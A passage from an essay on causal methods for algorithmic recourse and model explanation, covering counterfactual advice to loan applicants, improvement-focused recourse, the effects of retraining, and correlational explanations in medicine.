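A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant how her file would have had to differ for the decision to change. If she uses it as advice, she has to change her actual circumstances, and one change can cause others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves people if their salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $25,000 short.

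According to a counterfactual explanation, she would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her balance. That would be enough, because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $25,000 raise implied by the explanation is two and a half times as large as the one she needs.

Advice like this can also fail completely. A farmer might plant rice at a higher altitude because a model predicts a better yield there, but higher fields are colder, which could cancel the gain. Karimi and his co-authors prove that making just the changes in a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if those changes don't affect other features. They propose searching for the easiest action that would succeed after accounting for its effects.

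*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) applies the same idea to graphs. It proves that an ordinary partial dependence plot shows only a feature's direct effect on the model's output, with all other features held fixed. For the applicant above, that plot would show each extra dollar of salary adding one point. A plot of the total effect, which lets her savings grow as well, would show each extra dollar adding two and a half points.

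Changes that improve an applicant's score may not make the applicant any more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the decision, from *improvement*, a change in the fact that the decision is supposed to reflect. In its example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious. Getting vaccinated would lower her actual risk of infection.

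Their method recommends only actions that affect the causes of the outcome. They tested it on four sets of simulated people, two based partly on real situations. In the three sets where people could change the prediction without changing the outcome, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse of the kind Karimi proposed led to almost no improvement. For example, these methods recommended that applicants for a programming job be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. König's method recommended getting a degree or more work experience.

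People who had followed the acceptance advice were also unlikely to be accepted by other models of similar accuracy. Banks regularly retrain their models, so an applicant could follow all the advice and still be refused. The improvement advice nearly always still worked when the model changed, but it took more effort to follow.

An applicant may reasonably prefer the easier route of raising her score without changing her prospects of repaying. If 70 of every 100 people with her features would repay, and she is one of the 70, the higher score only corrects a mistake. But the bank can't tell her apart from the other 30, who may end up with loans they can't afford. Like other recourse, improvement advice also doesn't help applicants contest a decision, as König and colleagues acknowledge.

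### What happens when everyone follows the advice

Advice that raises applicants' scores without making them more likely to repay also makes the model less accurate. Suppose that 80 of 100 people with three credit cards repay their loans, compared with 60 of 100 people with one card, because careful borrowers tend to collect cards over the years. The bank's model gives higher scores to people with three cards, so the bank tells refused applicants to get more. If everyone with one card opens two dummy accounts, there will be 200 people with three cards, of whom 140 repay. The bank can then no longer use the number of cards to predict who will repay, and once it retrains the model, getting more cards will not raise an applicant's score.

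Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study this cycle in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. They look for a stable model, one that the bank would get again if it retrained on people who had already followed the model's advice. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if applicants do not respond too strongly, under assumptions that include a linear score and known causal relationships. In their experiments, which used partly simulated and real credit data, models that accounted for these relationships gave people less reason to manipulate features that do not affect repayment.

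All these methods are limited by the causal knowledge they need. König and his co-authors gave every method correct knowledge in their experiments, but acknowledge that it is rarely available in practice. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recourse generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which nobody can work out from observational data alone. Methods that need only partial knowledge offer weaker guarantees. For now, even without a complete causal diagram, a bank could at least use common sense to avoid recommending actions that plainly have no effect on repayment, such as opening more accounts.

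### Newer causal methods

Some recent methods look for causes of the model's output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020; journal version 2025) explains outputs in terms of features that mean something to people, instead of single pixels. Such features can correlate with the output without influencing it. Suppose that very ill patients tend to have enlarged hearts and to be X-rayed with portable machines. A model that responds only to the machine will give high scores to people with enlarged hearts, although the heart has no influence on the score. The method therefore allows for unmeasured common causes. But even if it correctly identifies the portable machine as the cause of the score, it does not show what makes patients ill.

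Other methods concentrate on the data. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and his co-authors describe PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend Pattern to more complicated models. Under stated conditions, both give importance only to features associated with the outcome. That would stop a doctor from pursuing a suppressor, but it would not exclude asthma, which was associated with survival. Someone would still have to know about the intensive care that asthma patients received to reject asthma as a reason for sending patients home.

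### Correlations as hypotheses

Defenders of correlational explanations reply that such explanations can suggest what to investigate. Caruana and his co-authors say their model explains its predictions accurately but rests on correlation, and they use it mainly to raise questions. It showed the risk of dying from pneumonia jumping at about age 67 and again at 86. The earlier jump might reflect changes in health insurance or activity after retirement. The later one could reflect a difference in how doctors treat patients over 85, or an accident of the data. Training the model on other patients would be an easy way to start testing these possibilities.

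Zhao and Hastie also think that partial dependence plots can suggest causal hypotheses, which researchers should then test with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Haufe and colleagues are more sceptical, because a method that highlights suppressors can lead researchers to investigate features unrelated to the outcome. If the method highlights the same feature every time, people may also become convinced that the feature matters.

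The harm a false lead does depends on how people use it. A researcher who tests it loses some time, but a doctor who acts on it immediately could send an asthmatic patient home. The asthma rule was useful because the researchers asked doctors about it, and the doctors knew what happened to asthmatic patients in hospital.

Testing is often difficult in medicine, since it would usually be unethical to withhold care at random. A bank has more freedom. If it suspects that a short credit history is only a proxy for unsteady work, it can add employment records, retrain the model and see whether the weight on credit history shrinks. It could also test whether clearing debts makes people more likely to repay, by offering a randomly chosen half of its borrowers help with clearing theirs and comparing the two halves' default rates.
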